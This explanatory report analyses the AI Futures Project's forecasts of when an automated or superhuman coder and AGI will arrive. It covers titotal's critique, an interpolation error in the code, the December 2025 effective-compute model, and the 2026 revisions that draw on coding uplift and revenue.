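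The second-largest change was to the shape of growth. The share of Lifland's simulations in which doubling times shrink from the start fell from 45% in April to 25% in the updated time-horizon model. According to titotal, doubling times still lengthen in another 10%, and in the rest they stay constant until the horizon reaches a randomly chosen length, then start to shrink.

The share of simulations in which doubling times shrink at some point therefore rose from 45% to about 90%. This change still moved the median five months later, because fewer simulations get the full benefit of early shrinkage, and those in which it starts late get only part of it. In one of titotal's examples, shrinkage starts at a horizon of 0.045 work-months, or about seven hours. With Lifland's median inputs, reaching a 10-year horizon then takes 50 months of progress, compared with 37 if doubling times shrink from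 the outset and 73 if they never do.

titotal saw no good reason for a delayed start. If growth is still exponential when the simulation begins, the recent speedup in METR's data can't be evidence for the shrinkage that comes later. Lifland's reason was that he found the arguments for shrinking doublings stronger at longer horizons. This also explains why the same change made the benchmarks-and-gaps median slightly earlier. In April he had used the same probability in both models, even though that model's extrapolation starts from a longer horizon.

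The schedules for staff and computing power affected only the benchmarks-and-gaps median, probably because more of that model's simulations reach the years when growth is slower.

The update widened the distribution and moved it later. In the time-horizon model, the early end of the 80% interval moved by six months, from October 2025 to April 2026, while the late end moved by 13 years, from 2039 to 2052. The most likely year moved only from 2026 to 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo said in their reply to titotal that the updated models still gave about a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

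titotal considered the update an improvement in some respects, such as its uncertainty about the rate of shrinkage, but objected to the added complexity. The new research equations had little explanation when titotal read them, and Lifland had not tested them against past data. Even so, leaving out diminishing returns also amounts to an assumption about research, and on Lifland's figures that assumption was worth more than a year.

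### The interpolation error

The update also left in place the coding error that had distorted the backcasts. The published code interpolated the whole research speedup, while Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives

V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) · ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^(p/P)

The speedups at the start and end, m₀ and m₁, are 1.1 and 8.5 at Lifland's medians. At the halfway point, the published code gives a speedup of 3.06, the geometric mean of those two numbers. The intended speedup is 1.87, which is 1 plus the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5. The next table extends the calculation to other points.

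| Share of required progress completed | Speedup in the published code | Intended speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The intended version reflects Lifland's intuition that doubling the percentage by which AI speeds up research is about equally hard at any level, so going from 1% to 2% would take about as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. Most of the speedup therefore comes late in the intended version, whereas the published code made much of it come earlier.

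With computing power included, the overall pace at the halfway point should have been 1.43 times the 2024 pace instead of 2.03. Adding up the days with the intended formula gives

calendar wait = P · (1 − ln((1 + m₁)/(1 + m₀)) / ln((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1)))

With Lifland's medians, this comes to 65% of P, compared with 52% in the published code. The median simulation needed 60 months of progress, so the wait rises from 31 months to 39. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting the error in the original model moved the median by about nine months, close to this rough estimate of eight. The estimate leaves out the slowdown in staff and computing growth that the model assumes for the end of the decade, which may explain the difference.

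The correction delays slower simulations more. With median inputs, it adds about five months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last and about ten months if doubling times are constant.

The response also acknowledged a smaller problem with the starting value of 1.1. The simulation counts progress in months at the 2024 pace, so this value should have been relative to 2024. But the forecasters thought AI was already speeding up research by between 3% and 8% during that year, so part of the 10% speedup was already in the baseline. If the speedup in 2024 was 5%, measuring both the start and end values relative to it adds roughly three months to the median case, which the nine-month figure doesn't include.

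### The combined shift

The May update and the interpolation fix together move the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The update accounts for 18 of those 27 months and the fix for the other nine. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%.

The separate effects behind this shift add up to 30 months, six of which came from the two changes to the growth shape. Most of the rest came from changes to how the model turns research into progress. None of the corrections changed the current doubling time, the starting horizon or the required horizon. Lifland raised the probability that doubling times would eventually shrink, though someone who saw only the two medians might think he had become much less confident that they would.

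By early December 2025, the team favoured a longer current doubling time of about 5.5 to 6 months. With the interpolation fixed, increasing it from 4.5 to 5.5 months would delay the superhuman coder by about another 11 months if doubling times are constant, or about five months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The November 2029 result does not include this change.

New measurements were not the main reason for that change, but the response did check the old figure against GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. The implied doubling time is about seven months if counted from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. The response put it at about four months counting from 1 April, when the simulation starts, but it used a gap of 3.2 months. The actual gap is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months. From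 either starting date, the horizon had grown more slowly than the forecast's median, although one model is weak evidence.

The AI Futures Project defended the original model by arguing that large corrections are normal in a field this new. According to its response, corrections can also make forecasts earlier, and fixing some key estimates in Davidson's model would move its median from around 2040 to around 2030. The new date for the superhuman coder was also well within Lifland's original 80% interval, which ran to 2039. These are reasonable arguments for publishing an uncertain model, but they are also reasons not to put much weight on the month or even the year of its median, which a single coding error moved by nine months.

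Lifland and Kokotajlo at first wrote that titotal's criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. They later edited the reply to concede that the resulting changes plausibly could. Lifland's own overall median in April had been 2030, partly to allow for unknown mistakes. In December 2025 he wrote that this looked more accurate than the benchmarks-and-gaps model's output of December 2028. The corrected time-horizon median is within a few months of his original overall median.

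### January 2027 or September 2028

The May changes show the effect of adjusting the probabilities of different growth shapes. The AI Futures Project also compared the shapes directly by running the original time-horizon model with every other input at its median. In those runs, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in September 2028 if doubling times stay constant.

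The two runs differ by 20 months, although the formula for the wait gives a difference of 36 months with the same inputs. The research speedup in the published code cuts both waits to 52% of their length, which reduces the 36-month difference to about 19. The remaining month could be due to the slower growth in human research that the model assumes from about 2028, which would affect only the later run.

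Correcting the interpolation error makes the growth shape more important. Both waits then fall to 65% instead of 52%, and the difference between them grows to about 24 months. The less AI speeds up research, the more months the assumption of shrinking doubling times takes off the wait.

The 20-month figure also assumes that the speedup depends on the fraction of progress completed. A forecaster could instead make it depend on the time horizon, reasoning that more capable AI systems help more. When doubling times shrink, most of the waiting comes early, while horizons are short and AI systems help little. Much more of it comes at long horizons if doubling times are constant, and by then AI systems help a great deal. If the speedup in the published code rose with each doubling of the horizon, the two runs would differ by about 15 months instead of 19.

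Both of these dates come from single runs. In the response, when the growth shape was fixed, a run with median inputs gave nearly the same date as the median of many simulations. The simulated median can be slightly earlier because the wait is the doubling time, which has a skewed distribution, multiplied by the number of doublings, which has a roughly symmetric one. This puts the median of the product a little below the product of the medians.

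### Without shrinkage, the research speedup or both

In his May appendix, Lifland calls the shrinkage of doubling times built into the growth shape "inherent", to distinguish it from faster doublings caused by AI doing research. To test each effect, he charted the updated models without inherent shrinkage, without the research speedup, and without either. Another set of charts compares simulations in which doubling times always shrink from the start with simulations in which they never do.

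The appendix presents these results as probability charts and gives no medians in the text. According to the appendix, inherent shrinkage matters much more in the time-horizon model than in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, while the research speedup is important in both. In their reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that without inherent shrinkage, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is much less likely, but the probability is still above 10%.

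The original time-horizon model gives a rough idea of how large these effects are. In the next table, the dates that include a research speedup come from the AI Futures Project. The others are calculated from Lifland's median inputs and leave out the assumed slowdown in staff and computing growth.

| Growth shape | With the research speedup | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | January 2027 | mid-2028 |
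| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | mid-2031 |

Removing either assumption delays the superhuman coder by about a year and a half. Removing both delays it by about four and a half years, well over the sum of the separate delays, because the speedup takes more months off a long wait than a short one. Including the assumed slowdown would push the mid-2031 date even later, since this run has the most progress left to make when the slowdown begins.

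Neither assumption, therefore, shifts the forecast by a fixed number of years. Assuming constant doubling times delays the forecast date by 20 months if AI speeds up research as much as it does in the published code, and by about three years if AI doesn't speed up research at all.

In an online discussion of the forecast, a commenter guessed that the research speedup in Lifland's model would make the superhuman coder arrive about 1.5 times as fast, and considered anything from 1.25 to 2 plausible. The commenter expected that removing the speedup would move the median from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031, then ran the code and got a median of March 2031.

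The 2029 starting point matches the original benchmarks-and-gaps model, for which titotal found a four-year delay. That delay would put the median near the end of 2032, almost two years later than the commenter's result, so the two runs probably used different settings. For the time-horizon model, Lifland's median inputs imply that progress in the published code was about 1.9 times as fast on average from start to finish. The version he had meant to write gives 1.54, very close to the commenter's guess.

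## The December 2025 model and its dates under constant and shrinking doubling times

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its April model with one that measures each doubling by the effective compute it requires instead of the months it takes. The growth factor d now sets how that requirement changes from one doubling to the next. How long a doubling takes also depends on how fast effective compute is growing, so even with d at 1, doublings can get shorter or longer in calendar time.

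The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model still starts from METR's trend and a guess at the horizon an automated coder (AC) needs. It then allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, AI speeding up research, and doublings that get easier for other reasons. The April model did this too, but more crudely.

### From effective compute to a date

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so it quadruples if a company doubles its hardware and halves the computing its methods need. Thomas Kwa of METR summarised how the model projects software efficiency, S, in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In his notation,

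growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

β sets how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Research effort is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, multiplied by its research taste. That rate depends on coding labour, which comes from both people and AI systems, and on the computing power available for experiments.

Research effort grows much more slowly than the number of AI coders. Multiplying the coding workforce by 100 speeds up coding only about tenfold, and faster coding helps less when the company can't run more experiments. With Kokotajlo's settings, coding speeds up tenfold in about May 2030.

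Time horizons have only one purpose in the model, which is to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Project effective compute as if only people did the research, and match it by date with METR's trend. This shows how much effective compute a doubling of the horizon costs now.
2. Extend that relationship to the required horizon, with each doubling costing d times as much as the one before. The total is the effective compute an AC needs.
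3. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI systems can do at each level of effective compute. The curve matches today's estimated coding speedup and reaches 100% at the AC level.
4. Project effective compute again, now with AI systems doing that share of the coding, until it reaches the AC level.

If the next doubling of the horizon requires c doublings of effective compute, then the next n require c(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d). This is the earlier formula for the wait, with c in place of T. When effective compute doubles g times a year, the kth doubling of the horizon takes c·dᵏ⁻¹/g years.

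Rough figures show how much g matters. In a simpler model of its own, METR assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. Together, these make effective compute grow 13-fold a year, or 3.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months at that pace, each horizon doubling takes 1.7 doublings of effective compute. The next table keeps that requirement fixed (d = 1) and changes only the growth of effective compute.

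| Growth of effective compute | Doublings per year | Time for the horizon to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current pace | 3.7 | 5.5 months |
| Software progress twice as fast | 6.0 | 3.4 months |
| Computing power grows only 1.25-fold a year | 2.6 | 7.7 months |
| Both changes | 5.0 | 4.1 months |

The third row probably understates the slowdown, because a company that adds less computing power can run fewer extra experiments, so its software would also improve more slowly.

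At Lifland's later median for d, 0.92, the ninth doubling of the horizon requires about half as much effective compute as the first. Growth in effective compute could therefore halve by then without the horizon taking longer to double.

### Constant doublings: 2034 or 2030

Kokotajlo set d to 1 to test what would happen if successive doublings did not get easier. With his other parameters fixed, this moved the AC date five years later, to 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. When he also shortened the current doubling time to about four months, roughly the pace since companies began expanding reinforcement learning, the model's AC date was 2030.

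The shorter doubling time therefore closes four years of the five-year gap. A forecaster who rejects shrinking doubling times can still get within about a year of Kokotajlo's date by assuming that the recent pace will last.

The formula shows why a shorter constant doubling time can replace a shrinking one when the required horizon is months long, but not when it is a century. Over nine doublings, a constant doubling time of four months needs almost the same amount of effective compute as a 5.5-month doubling time with a d of 0.92. Over 15, the constant trend needs about 22% more, and the difference keeps growing.

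METR's chart isn't enough to determine which description is right, and Kokotajlo expected the fast pace to fade. If it fades, the relevant date for constant doublings is closer to 2034 than to 2030, and the choice of d again matters a great deal.

### Whether the required horizon should stay fixed

Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept his other parameters fixed, particularly the horizon an AC needs. He normally takes a horizon of X to mean that a company would do better to hire a person for coding tasks much longer than X and use the AI for tasks much shorter than X. A constant doubling time never leads to an infinite horizon, so someone who insists on a constant doubling time must define horizons differently, and the horizon an AC needs may then differ too.

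He has illustrated his reading with a toy model, which a reader restated in comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. An AI system starts a task ahead of a person but improves its work less with each extra hour. Its horizon is the time at which the person catches up:

horizon = AI's head start / (person's gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

If an AI starts 10 points ahead of a person but gains one point an hour less, the person catches up after 10 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI gains only 0.1 points an hour less, the horizon is 100 hours, and if it gains as much as the person, the person never catches up. So as the AI's hourly gain improves steadily, its horizon grows faster and faster.

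The reader, a physicist, objected that returns to extra time diminish and eventually reach a ceiling. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were too simple but said curved versions gave the same qualitative result. The toy model makes an infinite horizon easier to understand, but it doesn't show how close current systems are to matching people's hourly gains.

The physicist preferred a constant trend with a lower required horizon. The physicist argued that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software writes it for about 10 years, so an AI with a 10-year horizon would exceed what any one person could do, and that an 80% horizon of one month might be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo called this combination of assumptions reasonable and said the team had built the model so that users could express it.

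Lifland's requirement is 125 years, which the website rounds to 130. Kwa thought even three years was far more than AI systems would need before experiments and research taste, rather than coding, became the bottleneck. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo agreed with Kwa about the 125-year figure and said this was a large part of why he had set his own requirement lower. Another commenter defended a high figure as an allowance for tacit knowledge, the undocumented understanding that people build up on a long project.

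The required horizon and d can offset each other exactly. Going from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes to 125 work-years takes 19 doublings. With d at 0.92, those 19 doublings take as much effective compute as 10 doublings would at a constant amount per doubling, and 10 doublings would only bring the horizon to about two and a half work-months. A forecaster who assumes constant compute per doubling and a required horizon of two and a half work-months therefore gets the same AC date as one who assumes a d of 0.92 and a required horizon of 125 work-years. This holds however fast effective compute grows, because both forecasters require the same amount of it.

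Changing d to 1 while keeping the 125-year requirement therefore combines a trend that never reaches an infinite horizon with a requirement chosen by someone who expects horizons to become infinite. The resulting date shows how sensitive the model is to d, but few people who believe in constant doubling times would require 125 years.

### A reader's date of 2042

That combination probably explains why a reader who set d to 1 on the project's website soon after the model's release got an AC in 2042, eight years later than Kokotajlo got with the same value.

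The reader didn't list the other settings, but the AI Futures Project later explained that the website loaded Lifland's parameters by default until some time after the January 2026 news coverage. Those parameters include the 125-year requirement, and a long requirement matters most when doubling times don't shrink.

One of the model's developers had meanwhile tried several changes to the website's starting settings, and reported the results under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

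| Change from the starting settings | AC date |
| --- | --- |
| d raised to 0.99 | January 2040 |
| Current doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 |
| Required horizon raised to its maximum, d to 0.95 | July 2038 |
| The same, with a current doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 |

The January 2040 date for d = 0.99 is consistent with the reader's 2042 date for d = 1. The table also confirms that the current doubling time, the required horizon and d are largely interchangeable. Each affects the AC date through the amount of effective compute an AC needs, so a forecaster can reach 2040 without assuming nearly constant doubling times.

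If the horizon kept doubling every 5.5 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would reach 125 work-years in mid-2034. For it to get there in 2042 instead, doublings must take 10 to 11 months on average. Each doubling still requires the same growth in effective compute, so that growth must slow to about half its current pace, even with AI systems helping. The model assumes that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly from around the end of the decade, so many of the years before 2042 have slower growth.

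With d at 0.92, the same calculation gives early 2030, close to the late-2030 median of Lifland's simulations. The AC arrives before the slowdown has much effect.

In the April model, the research speedup narrowed the gap between the dates under constant and shrinking doubling times from 36 months to about 20. In the December model with Lifland's settings, the gap widens from about four years at a steady pace of progress to at least 11 years, because AI adds less to research and the inputs grow more slowly later on.

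METR's February note gives an even later date, 2049, which Kwa also associated with a d of 1. Neither he nor the reader published a full list of settings, so the seven-year difference is hard to explain. The AI Futures Project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default, and making the reader's change with those settings should have given a date in the mid-2030s.

### The five years from January 2027 to December 2031

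The delay between the April and December models had little to do with doubts about shrinking doublings. To compare them, the AI Futures Project ran both with Lifland's median parameters and dated the older milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). With shrinking doublings, the April time-horizon model gives January 2027, and the December model gives December 2031. The project divided the five years as follows:

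| Cause | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less research speedup from AI before the SC | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as an input to software progress | 1 year |

The largest item combines two changes. In the December model, software improvements become harder to find, and AI systems have a smaller effect on research on the way to the SC. The interpolation error in the April code accounts for about half of the second change, and the project's choice of a less optimistic method accounts for the rest. Lifland's 2025 corrections to the old model had already covered much of this item.

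The fourth cause is that software progress in the December model also depends on computing power. In the April model, it depended only on labour, so AI systems that wrote code faster directly increased progress. In the December model, researchers need computing power to test what the coders produce, which limits the speedup even if AI systems can supply almost unlimited code.

About 0.6 years of the first item came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's April median implied. The project noted that this leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success. The breakdown's horizon evidence therefore comes from the success rate that showed less recent progress. Still, the project said improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

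Both runs assume shrinking doubling times, so their growth shapes differ only in the shrinkage factor, which rises from 0.9 to 0.92. With the April inputs, this change adds about five months of progress, which that model's research speedup reduces to two and a half calendar months. With a 5.5-month doubling time and a 125-year requirement, it adds about four calendar months. Weaker shrinkage therefore explains between two and four months of the five-year delay.

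Lifland's increase in the required horizon from 10 work-years to 125 has a similarly small effect on the date when doubling times shrink. It adds three months of progress if d is 0.9, compared with 16 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months.

The delay is only three and a quarter years when measured from September 2028, the April model's date with constant doublings. The project preferred the five-year comparison because the December model's median assumes shrinking doublings. This is the right choice for separating the causes, since starting from September 2028 would combine a change that makes the date earlier with several that make it later. Lifland had also become more confident in shrinking doublings over the period, which reduced the delay.

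The single runs are typical. When the project compared full sets of simulations, the December model's median was also about five years later than the April model's. In the December simulations, the SC had a 9% chance of arriving before the April median.

### The forecasters' own medians

Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the model's dates differently. The next table gives their medians for the AC and for Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone closest to AGI.

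| Forecaster | Milestone | Model | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | AC | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | AC | about 2029 | about 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | about the end of 2030 | December 2030 |

Lifland's mid-2036 date is inferred from his statement that his overall TED-AI median is a year and a half earlier than the model's. Kokotajlo's model dates are also inferred, from his test with constant doubling times and his decision to keep his median the same as the model's.

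Lifland moved the AC date later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for the possibility that companies run short of useful training data. He thought the new model needed a smaller allowance than the April one because the team had tested it more thoroughly. His overall distribution for the AC puts a 10% chance on arrival by mid-2027 and 10% on arrival after 2085.

He moved TED-AI in the other direction because the model leaves out two ways AI could speed up its own development after coding is automated. AI could help design and produce better chips, and it could automate much of the wider economy. His model medians put TED-AI more than five years after the AC, while his overall medians are two and a half years apart.

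Kokotajlo felt that the AC was more likely to be less than five years away than the model suggested, but he mostly deferred to the model. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and he thought caution was a reason for later ones. He kept the median, widened the range on both sides, and gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

Assuming constant doublings delays the AGI date by more than it delays the AC. Kwa noticed that raising the growth factor d from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from the AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) from 2.7 years to more than four. ASI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One of the developers found that a longer current doubling time had almost the same effect if it delayed the AC to the same date. This is probably because computing power is growing more slowly by then, so the next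 stage also takes longer.

### The January 2026 clarification

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of both forecasters' AGI medians to correct the news coverage that had compared an old modal year with new medians. These are the entries since *AI 2027*:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | no entry | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | no entry |
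| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed his first two-year delay to the corrections to the April model and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down ("downlift"). He attributed the second to early results from the December model. In November, Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Neither forecaster cited a loss of confidence in shrinking doubling times.

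Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in mid-2022 and 2035 in mid-2024. He then moved to earlier dates, partly because of early versions of the April model, and in January 2026 he returned to his mid-2024 median.

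## The 2026 revisions: a faster current doubling time

On 2 April 2026, three months after releasing its December model, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder (AC) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, the milestone closest to AGI, also moved about a year and a half earlier. Applied to their January figures, that shift puts AGI at about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

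Both forecasters had previously used a current doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

### What moved the April dates

The update lists four changes to the time-horizon inputs: the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, new measurements (of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6), the shorter doubling time, and a lower required horizon for Kokotajlo. He cut his requirement from three work-years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

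The forecasters shortened the doubling time partly because the trend was steeper on METR's revised tasks and partly because the new models stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. The revised tasks' only other effect is to raise the starting horizon, which changes the forecast little. If they lengthened GPT-5's 80% horizon by 55%, as they did its 50% horizon, the AC would arrive about a month sooner.

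The project didn't say how many months each change shifted the dates, but the formula for the wait gives an estimate. The next table starts from GPT-5's original 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025 and assumes that effective compute keeps growing at a steady pace. The first column of dates uses Lifland's growth factor of 0.92, since the project mentioned no change to the growth shape in its update.

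| Kokotajlo's doubling time and required horizon | d = 0.92 | Constant doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 months, 3 work-years | 47 months (July 2029) | 76 months (November 2031) |
| 4 months, 3 work-years | 34 months (June 2028) | 55 months (March 2030) |
| 4 months, 1 work-year | 32 months (April 2028) | 49 months (August 2029) |

With d at 0.92, the estimated dates are close to the published ones. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 13 of the 15 months between the first row and the last, and the lower requirement accounts for the other two. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, each of which takes about six weeks by that stage. If every doubling took the same time, the same two changes would have moved the date 27 months earlier.

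The formula explains less of the change in Lifland's forecast. If he kept his 125-year requirement, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4.5 months brings the date forward by ten months, but his published median moved by about a year and a half. Part of the difference is probably because an AC that arrives in 2030 instead of 2032 avoids some of the model's years of slower growth in computing power and staff.

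On the same arithmetic, Lifland's inputs still put the AC 13 months later than Kokotajlo's. Four of those months come from their different doubling times and nine from their different required horizons. Their published medians were two years apart, so Lifland's other inputs and his allowance for mistakes in the model presumably also matter.

### How solid the faster pace was

New evidence was the main reason for the April revision, though it had played only a small part in the December delay. In December Kokotajlo had expected the fast pace to fade, but it hadn't. The project also cited the commercial success of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. Some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respect were also still predicting automated research sooner than the project did, but the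 project gave their claims little weight.

Part of the shorter doubling time comes from METR's change of tasks, but other measures sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. This supports a shorter current doubling time, but it doesn't show that the doubling time will keep getting shorter.

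Estimating a shorter current doubling time also requires enough data. After the jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried a doubling time of one month. Seven doublings from a horizon of 87 hours would take AI systems past five work-years by the end of 2026. With the same doubling time and otherwise default settings, the AI Futures Project's model gave a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that can automate all AI research, in January 2027. The post cautioned that the doubling time might well change. Over just two months, a factor-of-two error in one measurement adds or removes a whole doubling, enough to change the estimated doubling time from one month to two.

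### Forecasting from coding uplift

On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of forecasting when the AC will arrive that don't use time horizons, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They did so because it is unclear what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because people disagree strongly about how much shorter each successive doubling gets.

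Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes the software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extend the growth of uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every T months,

wait = T · log₂((uplift at AC − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

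Because so few doublings are left, the wait depends less on whether they speed up or slow down. It is 18 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 25 months if each takes 10% more. In the earlier worked example, the same two assumptions gave dates for the 10-year horizon that were almost 11 years apart.

The forecasters also expect uplift minus 1 to grow more steadily than the time horizon as effective compute increases, though they still expect it to speed up near the AC. In their full model, the S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do reaches 100% before it levels off. Far from that point, uplift grows nearly exponentially.

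The full model uses the present uplift and its doubling time to position this curve, then calculates how much effective compute AI systems need to do all the coding. The uplift at the AC is therefore an output of the model, with a median of 32. Kokotajlo used 20 in the simple version because the full model doesn't account for the possibility that AI systems do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

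However, uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported a geometric mean of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement Kokotajlo uses, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour. The next table shows the effect of changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

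| Input changed | Doublings needed | AC date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at the AC | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

The present uplift now matters more than the target, whereas the reverse was true with time horizons. A programmer would find uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 similar, but their gains above 1 differ by 2.3 doublings, which moves the AC date by a year.

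The doubling time is also based on little evidence. Lifland and colleagues compared two surveys of Anthropic staff, seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. Uplift minus 1 therefore doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. They lengthened the figure to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

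The forecasters argued that even if employees exaggerate, the growth is real unless the exaggeration has increased. But the earlier survey's figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later survey's is a geometric mean. The corrected doubling time is also very sensitive to the earlier figure. If the true uplift in that survey had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time would be almost five months.

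One reader questioned whether uplift can predict the AC at all, arguing that a company can't dismiss its programmers if the AI produces nothing without them, however much faster it makes them. The full model partly addresses this by defining the AC through the range of tasks that AI systems can do alone. The simple version relies on the forecaster's guess of 20 to account for this.

### Forecasting from revenue

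The revenue method starts from the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The AI Futures Project found that this revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an AC.

Because the forecast ties revenue to capabilities instead of to the calendar, it can account for slower data-centre construction or AI speeding up research. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used a median of five to seven times a year, which is a doubling time of 4.3 to 5.2 months instead of the 3.6 months implied by tenfold growth.

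Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two further problems. Competition could hold revenue down no matter how capable the models become, and trial projects or supplier-financed spending could keep revenue rising without a matching gain in capability.

### The August medians

Each forecaster combined the three methods and gave uplift the most weight. They were more confident about the uplift an AC implies than about its time horizon or revenue, although time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and are a more direct test of coding ability than revenue.

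The August medians were somewhat earlier than those in April. Brendan Halstead, who had worked on the December model, gave his own forecast for the first time.

| Forecaster | AC median, April 2026 | AC median, August 2026 | 10% and 90% dates, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
| Halstead | none | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |
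| Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |

The August forecasts aren't exactly comparable with April's, because they assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow them down. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about this before. Its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

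The August version also fixed an error in the model's use of the current doubling time. The model had treated recent progress as if people alone had produced it, then added the effect of AI on research. Suppose effective compute would double 3.7 times a year with human researchers alone and doubles 4.0 times with AI's help, while the time horizon doubles every four months. The old method would project the next doubling to take 3.7 months, because it counted AI's help twice. The more AI contributes to research, the more this error makes forecasts too early.

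Halstead's median was later than his model's, partly because he doubted that uplift would keep growing at the same rate. AI systems might improve at narrow technical work faster than they become honest, reliable and good at judging evidence, and weakness in those areas could limit how much they help. His model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, which he reduced to 60%.

### What agreement between the methods can show

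Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave such similar dates. His combined model put the AC at about December 2027, and he moved his own median one month earlier. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and the agreement made him slightly more confident.

The agreement is evidence that his early date did not come only from assuming that time-horizon doublings get faster, or from setting the required horizon too low. If it had, the uplift method would have given a similar date only by coincidence. The agreement also suggests that his beliefs about coding, revenue and time horizons are consistent.

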